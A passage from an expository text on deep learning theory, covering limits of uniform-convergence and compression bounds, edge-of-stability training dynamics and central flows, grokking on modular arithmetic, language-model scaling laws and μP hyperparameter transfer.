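One response was to derive bounds for only the functions that training reaches. For example, networks trained on real data might stay close to their starting weights, and a bound could then depend on how far the weights move instead of how many there are.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained fully connected networks on different numbers of MNIST digits, using one example per step. With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68 because the weights moved further with more examples to fit. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of 3.3 while the bounds would rise by a factor of at least 6.6. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

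They then proved that in some cases no bound of this type can work, no matter how one restricts the class. In their simplest example, each input contains a few numbers that indicate its label, 1 or −1, and a great many that are pure noise. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its weights therefore contain the signal plus all the noise in the training set.

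Suppose there are 100 training examples with 100,000 noise numbers each. Multiplying the classifier's output by the correct label gives a score that is positive when the answer is right:

| Input | Score from signal | Score from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | About 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

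The classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 20,000 new examples, but it misclassifies every reversed example. Because the noise is symmetric, a reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original.

Uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds, requires that on almost every possible training set, all functions in the class have a training error close to their true error. The reversed sets are too common to leave out. The guarantee must therefore cover a classifier that gets every example in some data set wrong, even though its true error is close to zero. The bound must then be close to 100%, even if the class contains only classifiers that this training procedure produces and that do well on new data.

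Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. It learned to separate points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions, and its test error fell as the training set grew. When they moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. Its boundary between the classes was evidently simple on a large scale but dented around each training point. They conjecture that ordinary deep networks are similar. The theorem does not cover training with an explicit weight penalty, and it applies only to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do.

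### Counting bits

A different kind of bound depends on the particular network that training produced. Suppose we fix a code for writing down networks before seeing the data, and the trained network takes b bits in this code. With high probability, its gap is then at most about

√(b ln 2 / 2m)

With 50,000 examples, the bound is under 1 only if b is below about 144,000 bits. The small Inception network would have to be extremely compressible to meet this limit, which is less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

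This bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. Anyone with the images could recover all 50,000 random labels from a network that had memorised them. Those labels take 166,000 bits to write down, so the network can almost never be described in fewer bits, and the bound exceeds 1, as it should. A network that has learned a real pattern may have a much shorter description.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this idea. They start from a prior, which gives every function a probability in advance, and penalise the trained network more if its prior probability was low. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the bounds hold for any training procedure. When developers train a language model further by rewarding correct answers, the paper needs to encode only the change in the weights,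 because the original model exists before the new data arrive.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still describes many PAC-Bayes bounds on weights as vacuous for modern networks, along with the classical bounds. The best earlier results for language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data came from storing each weight in 4 bits. At a fixed number of bits per weight, doubling the model's size doubles the length of the code, so with the same data the bound gets looser, even though larger models usually do better.

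*Requential Coding* (2026) largely removes this mismatch with a shorter code that relies on training data generated by the models themselves. For models of various sizes trained on a single pass through 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), both the bound and the measured test loss improved with size. However, the code describes student models distilled from other models, while the test losses came from models trained normally. Nagarajan and Kolter had suggested that bounds for compressed networks might be good because compression removes the noise. In their linear example, they proved that such a bound cannot be transferred back to the original classifier.

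### Whether deep learning is special

Researchers disagree about how surprising the random-label result should be. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. Because statisticians had expected a close fit to noise to ruin predictions, the review *Deep learning* (2021) concluded that "a fundamentally new principle appears to be at work".

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that older theory can explain this behaviour and that much simpler models share it. He uses linear models to reproduce benign overfitting and double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. He explains the behaviour by a soft inductive bias, meaning that a model can represent almost anything but favours simple solutions. For example, a polynomial of high degree can pass through any set of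 points, but if the fitting procedure penalises higher powers more heavily, it will use them only where the data require them.

Zhang and colleagues had already found evidence for this view. They fitted the MNIST training labels exactly with a kernel method, which is linear in its adjustable parameters, and got a test error of 1.2% without regularisation. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but also raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, so a small norm was not a reliable sign of good generalisation.

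Wilson's argument is convincing about memorisation, and he accepts that deep learning differs from other methods in other ways. But we can't predict how well a particular flexible model will generalise just from knowing that such models can. In the table of random-label results, the small Inception network and the three-layer fully connected network both fitted all the true labels, but their test accuracies were 86% and 52%.

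### Training at the stability limit

Standard proofs that gradient descent works rely on the descent lemma: if the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηℓ/2) times the squared length of the gradient. This amount is positive when ℓ is below the stability limit, 2/η, so a network's loss would fall at every step if its sharpness stayed below that limit throughout training.

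In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples, so random batches could not cause any irregularity. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

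With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached that value. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the most curved direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss, the weights would have diverged. Instead, the sharpness stayed at about 200 for the rest of training, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

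In another run, lowering the learning rate partway through raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit, so the higher learning rate had evidently kept it from rising further.

The same behaviour occurred in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, each trained with both squared error and cross-entropy. It also occurred in a transformer trained on text, in deep linear networks and in standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually dropped near the end of training.

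A smaller learning rate can make the proofs apply, but training then takes far more steps. When the researchers approximated gradient flow for a VGG image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the limit throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. The descent lemma is therefore correct, but for this network it covers only runs that take at least 50 times as many steps as necessary.

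In ordinary training, which uses small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a value that anyone can calculate from the learning rate. But higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower, so something similar to the edge of stability may occur there too.

### Self-stabilisation

The descent lemma approximates the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is the same everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the next term in the Taylor expansion is enough to explain why training does not diverge. A loss with two weights, x and y, has all the necessary ingredients:

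L = ½(200 + y)x² − y

The curvature in the x direction is 200 + y. With η = 0.01, the x direction is therefore unstable whenever y is above zero. One step of gradient descent gives

new x = −(1 + 0.01y)x

new y = y + 0.01(1 − x²/2)

While x is small, y increases, because the term −y makes the loss fall in that direction. The curvature then passes 200, and x changes sign at every step and grows. But the change in y depends on x², so jumps to either side have the same effect, and once x is larger than √2 they push y back down. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, one cycle goes roughly as follows:

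| Step | Size of x | Curvature in the x direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 230 | 1.4 | 202.1 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 200 |
| 370 | 1.4 | 197.8 |
| 610 | 0.1 | 200 |

Real losses contain the same feedback. If the weights are displaced by a distance x along the most curved direction, the third-order term adds ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss. Each gradient descent step therefore includes a step towards lower sharpness, which grows with the square of the oscillation's size. Damian and colleagues call this process self-stabilisation.

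In the example, the loss can keep falling only if y keeps rising, so training makes no lasting progress. In a real network, the loss can also fall in many other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to a path along which the loss falls as usual but the sharpness never exceeds 2/η. Their predictions closely matched the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer trained on sentences.

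The theorem assumes that the sharpness would keep rising if nothing stopped it and that only one direction has reached the limit. It also covers only a limited number of steps. In real training, more directions reach the limit one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up trying to predict individual oscillations and derived an equation for the average path instead. With one unstable direction, it is

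dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The jumps average out because they go equally far in both directions, but their effect on the sharpness does not.

The equation still needs a value for σ². Measurements show that the sharpness remains at 2/η, and only one value keeps it there:

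σ² = −2(∇L·∇S) / |∇S|²

In the two-weight example this gives σ² = 2, the value of x² at which the two pushes on y cancel. With several unstable directions, a matrix of variances replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it uniquely. Below the limit, the oscillation term vanishes and the equation becomes ordinary gradient flow.

The loss always falls along a central flow, although the loss of the actual run goes up and down. The average loss of the actual run is predicted to be σ²/η higher than the loss on the flow, because the weights oscillate around it.

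For a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second direction became unstable at about step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillations in each direction, even when three directions were unstable and the individual jumps looked erratic.

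The researchers tested three image architectures on part of CIFAR-10 and three sequence architectures on a sorting task. The equations tracked the weights and the smoothed loss well in most runs. They were less accurate at large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and somewhat less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. A similar equation describes RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but it is slightly less accurate.

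The derivation is informal, so the evidence for central flows comes from these comparisons rather than from a proof. Using central flows to forecast a training run takes much more computation than the run itself, because solving the equation requires repeatedly calculating the directions in which the loss curves most and how their curvature changes. The researchers therefore tested only small networks. The equations do explain the run's average behaviour, including how the learning rate affects it. A larger learning rate speeds up training but confines it to flatter regions of the loss.

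### Why the sharpness rises

All these explanations take the initial rise in sharpness, known as progressive sharpening, as given. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why it happens, and the central-flow paper still calls it theoretically unexplained. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a new derivation of the threshold 2/η, where the rise stops, but this does not explain why sharpness rises towards it.

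In simple models, one can calculate how much the sharpness rises. For one balanced mode of strength s in a two-layer linear network, the sharpness starts at about s, dips to s/2 and ends at 2s. This change is small compared with the VGG classifier's 350-fold increase. In the infinitely wide networks that the neural tangent kernel describes, the curvature hardly changes, so that theory can't explain the rise either.

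Experiments have identified some of the factors that affect the rise in sharpness. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that the sharpness rises more with larger data sets, deeper networks and larger batches, while the effect of width is inconsistent. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming the rise without giving a mechanism. It finds that the sharpness increases only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to grow. These conditions help predict when the sharpness will rise, but they don't explain why lowering the loss of a real network leads to such sharply curved regions.

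Simon and colleagues class the edge of stability as a simple empirical law, comparable to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them. Before the sharpness reaches its limit, gradient descent often follows gradient flow closely, but the proven bounds on the distance between them grow exponentially with time and greatly overstate it. Researchers do not yet have an equivalent of the central flow for training with random batches.

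## Delayed generalisation on modular arithmetic

Researchers observed grokking, like the edge of stability, in experiments before anyone had a theory of it. A network that groks fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones for a long time, then improves on them sharply. These networks are small enough for researchers to examine their internal workings, so they understand grokking better than most such phenomena.

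### A training run that nobody stopped

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 96 + 3 is 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with about 400,000 weights each, to fill in the missing entries of tables for addition, division and other operations. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 follows 4.

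Their best-known run trained a network on a random half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by about step 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the number of steps test accuracy takes to reach a high level divided by the number training accuracy takes, which here is about 1,000. Test loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, which developers normally take as a reason to stop training.

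The discovery was an accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI left some experiments running for days instead of the hours they had intended. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop the training.

The delay depends heavily on the fraction of the table used for training. For one operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time to generalise by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together.

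On some operations, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helped generalisation most and more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives, although the million-step run did not use it.

### The algorithm in a one-layer transformer

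In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted these pairs but generalised to the rest after around 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers then worked out from the transformer's weights and internal values how it adds.

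The network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Modulo 7, each number is one seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, further round than the last. To add 5 and 4, start with their angles, 257.1° and 205.7°, and take the sine and cosine of each. Two identities then give the sine and cosine of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which give an angle of 102.9°, the position of the number 2. There is no need to subtract 7 from 9, because nine steps round the circle end at the same place as two.

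The network must also turn this angle into an answer. It gives each candidate c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, which it can compute from the sines and cosines it already has. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency 2, each number is two sevenths of a turn further round than the last, and so on. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
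|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With 113 numbers, any single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and some wrong answer a score of 0.998, so it barely separates them. The transformer used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If these had equal weight, the correct answer would total 5 and every wrong answer at most 2.6.

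The best evidence for this account comes from ablations, in which the researchers deleted part of the computation and measured the loss again. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers also traced how the hidden neurons affect the output and found ten relevant directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

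Finally, they replaced each of 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. This match would be hard to explain if the network were doing something else, but it is approximate, so it doesn't provide a guarantee like Gross and colleagues' compact proofs.

### What changed before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in the same run. They defined two progress measures, quantities that move smoothly while the accuracy barely changes. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the output, so this loss falls as the trigonometric algorithm improves. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorised answers.

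| Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the network learns the algorithm while its training and test losses stay flat. Test accuracy jumps only when the network also loses the memorised answers, which had been interfering with its output on new pairs. Test accuracy alone would therefore show no sign of progress for 8,000 passes.

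These measures did not forecast the jump. The key frequencies came from the finished network, so nobody could have computed the restricted loss during training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the transition would come. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) uses a less specific measure, which records how close each neuron's weights are to a single wave of any frequency. It rose steadily while a network learned to add four numbers modulo 11. Researchers could compute this measure during training, but only if they already knew from other networks to look for waves.

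### Writing down the weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a network simple enough to solve by hand. It has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their input. For addition modulo p, a neuron with frequency k receives

cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)

where n and m are the two numbers and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. Squaring this sum produces, among other terms, a wave that depends only on n + m. The neuron's outgoing weight to candidate answer q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron, the waves reinforce one another at the correct answer. Squaring also produces unwanted waves, for instance in n − m, but if the phases are otherwise random these largely cancel in a wide enough network.

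The formula uses no numbers from a trained network, so it can be treated as a prediction of where training ends. As predicted, networks trained by gradient descent had periodic weights, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. They also made better use of a limited number of neurons than the formula with random phases, because training had adjusted the phases to improve the cancellation. An earlier blog post had already described the algorithm in a transformer, so the idea of looking for waves was not new.

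Gromov had no corresponding formula for multiplication. Part of this gap is easy to fill because, as Power and colleagues had pointed out, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Gromov's formula also doesn't explain the delay. It describes a solution that generalises, but the memorising solution fits the training data too, and the formula doesn't determine which solution the network reaches first or how long it takes to change from one to the other.

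### A lazy start

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed that the network first fits its training examples in the lazy regime, using its random initial features, and learns useful features only later. Their model task has D random inputs, and the target is the square of one weighted combination of them. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while a network that adapts its features needs on the order of D. If the number of examples is between the two, a network that starts lazy should therefore fit them, fail on new ones at first, and improve once its features change.

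The account also predicts that the delay should depend on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes training lazier, because tiny changes in the weights can then fit the data. In the model task, raising this constant lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay. Lowering it also made grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The theory could not be solved for that network, yet it correctly predicted the effect of the change. However, it predicts only whether the delay grows or shrinks, not how many steps it lasts.

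*Position* (2025) takes this to mean that grokking is a special case of poor initialisation, avoidable by starting with smaller weights or scaling up the targets. That fits the earlier results of *Omnigrok* (2022), which produced weaker grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only with a somewhat non-standard set-up. Much of the conspicuous delay may come from small data sets and unsuitable starting weights. The delay doesn't require a neural network, since *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that Mallinar and colleagues observed it in a kernel method that adapts its features without gradient descent.

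### The disputed role of weight decay

The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. They attribute this to the trigonometric algorithm needing smaller weights than a memorised table, so that weight decay gradually favours it. Varma and colleagues developed this explanation into a theory of two competing mechanisms. They predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on too small a data set, and that a network trained on a data set of intermediate size would end up generalising only partly. They then confirmed both predictions, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts. This theory has the clearest record of predicting new behaviour of any theory of grokking.

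Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues' longest delay occurred without it, and Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularisation. Kumar and colleagues also showed a network whose weights grew while it grokked on modular arithmetic, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. They suggest that large starting weights had seemed important because such weights make training lazy.

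*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the move from lazy to rich training, which is compatible with both sets of experiments. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the length of the delay to the ratio between the size of the weights when the network memorises and their size when it generalises. On addition and multiplication, the delay grew in proportion to the logarithm of this ratio. On another task, sparse parity, the memorising weights were no larger than the generalising ones and there was no delay, as the theory requires. But both sizes have to be measured in training runs, so the relation cannot replace a run. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

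### Which features appear, and in what order

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the waves from the training equations of two-layer networks that start from very small weights. These networks move from saddle to saddle, and the loss plateaus near each one. During a plateau, every unused neuron turns towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error. The first to grow large enough sets off the next drop in the loss, and the rest then realign to the error that is left.

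One theoretical analysis of addition modulo p uses neurons that square their input and represents each number by the same pattern of p values, shifted by a different amount. Any such pattern is a sum of waves, and the analysis shows that the network learns the strongest wave first. In one example, p is 20 and the pattern contains three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss is 6.56 before the network learns any wave, then falls to 1.56, 0.31 and zero as it learns each one. The theory also gives the earliest time at which each wave can appear. This time depends on the inverse cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes it eight times as long, other things being equal. Simulated training followed the predicted order, and a numerical version of the theory closely matched the timing.

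All of this follows from the data and the starting weights, without reference to a trained network. But the theory does not cover grokking, because Kunin and colleagues train on the whole table and have no test set. It also could not have predicted the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, because the usual coding of numbers, a single 1 among zeros, contains all frequencies at equal strength, so the random starting weights determine which ones the network uses. There is also no general proof that training follows these alternating steps.

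*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) addresses the delay. In its two-layer networks, the output layer first fits the training examples using the hidden layer's random features. As the error shrinks, so does the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the small error that remains gives the hidden neurons a gradient roughly proportional to the strength of the decay. In simulations, networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 71 grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

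Each hidden neuron then changes its weights to increase a measure of how well its output correlates with the targets. For neurons that square their input, Tian finds every local maximum of this measure. When the task is addition modulo an odd number, each maximum is a wave of a single frequency. Experiments could not establish this, because finding such waves in a thousand networks would not rule out a different kind of feature in the next one. Linear neurons would have no features to learn, as in the XOR example, because every answer occurs equally often with every input.

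That result assumes the whole table. Tian also proves that a random sample of order M log M of the M² pairs is enough to preserve the maxima. The required share of the table should therefore fall by a factor of about 3.6 between M = 23 and M = 127. Experiments followed this trend closely, but because the theorem does not specify a constant factor, they test only how the required share changes with M, not its absolute size.

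The theory also led to a new experiment. If the output weights start at exactly zero, the first gradients to reach the hidden layer contain no noise from them, so the features should form sooner. The features did form sooner, by up to ten times in deeper networks. Tian also explained why large learning rates or small starting weights allow grokking without weight decay, but others had already reported those effects.

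### A formula for the delay

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculate when the change happens in a much simpler model, the diagonal linear network, with its one chain of weights per input. The weights start at size α, and the weight decay has strength β. With unlimited data, the network's overall coefficient w for one input, whose correct value is w*, follows

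dw/dt = −√(w² + α⁴e^(−2βt)) (w − w*) − βw

If α is large, the second term under the square root dominates at first, and every coefficient approaches its target at the same rate. This is lazy training. Weight decay shrinks that term exponentially until w² takes over, after which large coefficients change faster than small ones and the network moves to a sparse solution. The switch comes when α⁴e^(−2βt) has fallen to about 1, which is at

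t ≈ 2 ln(α)/β

For α = 10 and β = 0.01, this time is about 460. With limited data the switch comes at the same time, but the network fits its training examples much earlier, on a timescale of 1/α², or 0.01. In simulations with different large values of α, the test-error curves lined up when the researchers divided time by log α.

One can calculate this delay from two settings before training starts, which none of the theories of transformers allows. But the model computes only linear functions, and its task, regression with few relevant inputs, is unrelated to modular arithmetic. The timescales are derived heuristically, and because the switch never happens when β is zero, the model does not explain the runs that grokked without weight decay. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its theorems cover linear networks and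 ReLU networks with fixed gates, and its modular-addition runs are only illustrations.

### What knowing the code was worth

Power and colleagues had the complete code and could have printed every possible example on a few sheets of paper. Yet they found out only by running the program that a network stuck near chance after 100,000 steps would be almost perfect after a million. Running the program is the weak kind of prediction discussed at the start.

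Power and colleagues had already seen circles in pictures of their networks' output weights, but Nanda and colleagues took the network apart and gave theorists a definite algorithm to derive. Gromov wrote down weights that carry it out, and Kunin and colleagues and Tian proved how simplified networks come to learn the waves it uses. Probably no one would have chosen to prove these theorems without the experiments. The proofs also gave results that the experiments could not, such as a complete list of possible features and a rule for how the data requirement grows.

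They still don't cover the transformer that started this research. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls the theory of even this one task incomplete, and less is known about other tasks. Gromov could not say how to predict which operations a given architecture will learn to generalise. His networks also failed to generalise on x³ + xy² + y when trained on over 90% of the table, though it looks no more complicated than some operations they learned.

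## Forecasts and surprises in large language models

Anyone can repeat a modular-addition experiment hundreds of times, but developers of very large language models have to rely on forecasts from smaller ones. These forecasts have been much more accurate for a model's average loss than for its scores on particular tasks, and some important behaviour has been discovered only by testing finished models.

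### Extrapolating the loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p were always 1/11, as it would be for a model guessing among 11 equally likely tokens, the loss would be ln 11, or about 2.4.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. When data were plentiful, the loss of a model with N weights followed a power law:

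L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Suppose we have measured a loss of 4.02 with 1 million weights and 3.37 with 10 million. The ratio is 0.84. Going from 10 million to 1 billion weights takes two more tenfold increases, so we multiply 3.37 by 0.84 twice and predict a loss of 2.38.

The loss in this formula falls towards zero as N grows, which can't be right, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve had to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it. Later formulas add a constant for the loss that would remain however large the model. The next table compares the plain power law with one that has an invented constant of 1 and passes through the same two measurements.

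| Weights | Plain power law | Power law with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.86 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.47 |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 1.71 |

The two small models can't tell us which formula is right, and the forecasts drift apart as the models grow.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind for a commercial model. Shortly after training began, and without using partial results, the developers predicted GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. They fitted a power law with a floor to models trained by the same method with up to 10,000 times less compute, and the prediction was very accurate. However, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data, compute and training method, so nobody outside the company can repeat the fit.

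Scaling laws have been less consistent as a guide to dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. According to Kaplan and colleagues, 100 times as much compute calls for a model about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate, which means 10 times each. Their formula,

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

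where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants, is still the basis for most scaling laws, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount that developers trained early language models on too little data because they followed the first rule. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as which weights to count and how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of training. These details matter most in small models, which forecasts depend on.

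Lourie and colleagues found that tuning matters even more. They trained models with 4 to 34 million weights under many settings, fitted a law to the best results at each size, and tested it on models of up to 268 million weights. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

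Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding such a setting for the smaller model and about 73% for the larger one. With too few tries, the small models look worse than they are, and the fitted curve has the wrong slope.

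### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Large models are too expensive to train hundreds of times to find good settings. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a way to tune a small model and copy its settings, including the learning rate, to a large one.

Copying settings such as the learning rate directly from a small network to a wider one doesn't work. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the hidden layers widened from 256 to 8,192 neurons. A linear network with one input, n hidden neurons and one output shows why. Its output is (v·u)x, where x is the input, u lists the weights into the hidden layer and v lists the weights out of it. In the standard set-up, each entry of u starts with variance 1 and each entry of v with variance 1/n, so the output starts at a moderate size.

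One step with learning rate 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ depends on the error but not on the width. To first order in θ, the output changes by

θ(u·u + v·v)x ≈ θ(n + 1)x

With 100 hidden neurons the change is about 101θx, and with 10,000 it is about 10,001θx. A step size that suits the narrow network is about 100 times too large for the wide one.

The remedy is to start each entry of v with variance 1/n², divide the learning rate for v by n and multiply the learning rate for u by n. The change is then θ(u·u/n + n·v·v)x, or about 2θx at every width. This is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, one of the schemes in which infinitely wide networks still learn features. With Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, μP makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to their width.

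The researchers tuned a model with 13 million weights and copied its settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. With those settings, BERT-large beat its published results. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The theory covers changes in width, but the evidence that settings transfer across depth, batch size and training time came only from experiments with transformers. The paper listed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer.

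Weight decay later turned out to be central to learning rate transfer. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each update changed a layer's output in language models of different widths. μP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than its existing weights do, and that the difference grows with width. In the experiments, this assumption held only briefly at the start of training. For the rest of the run, wide and narrow layers needed updates of the same size relative to their weights, although μP prescribes smaller ones for wide layers.

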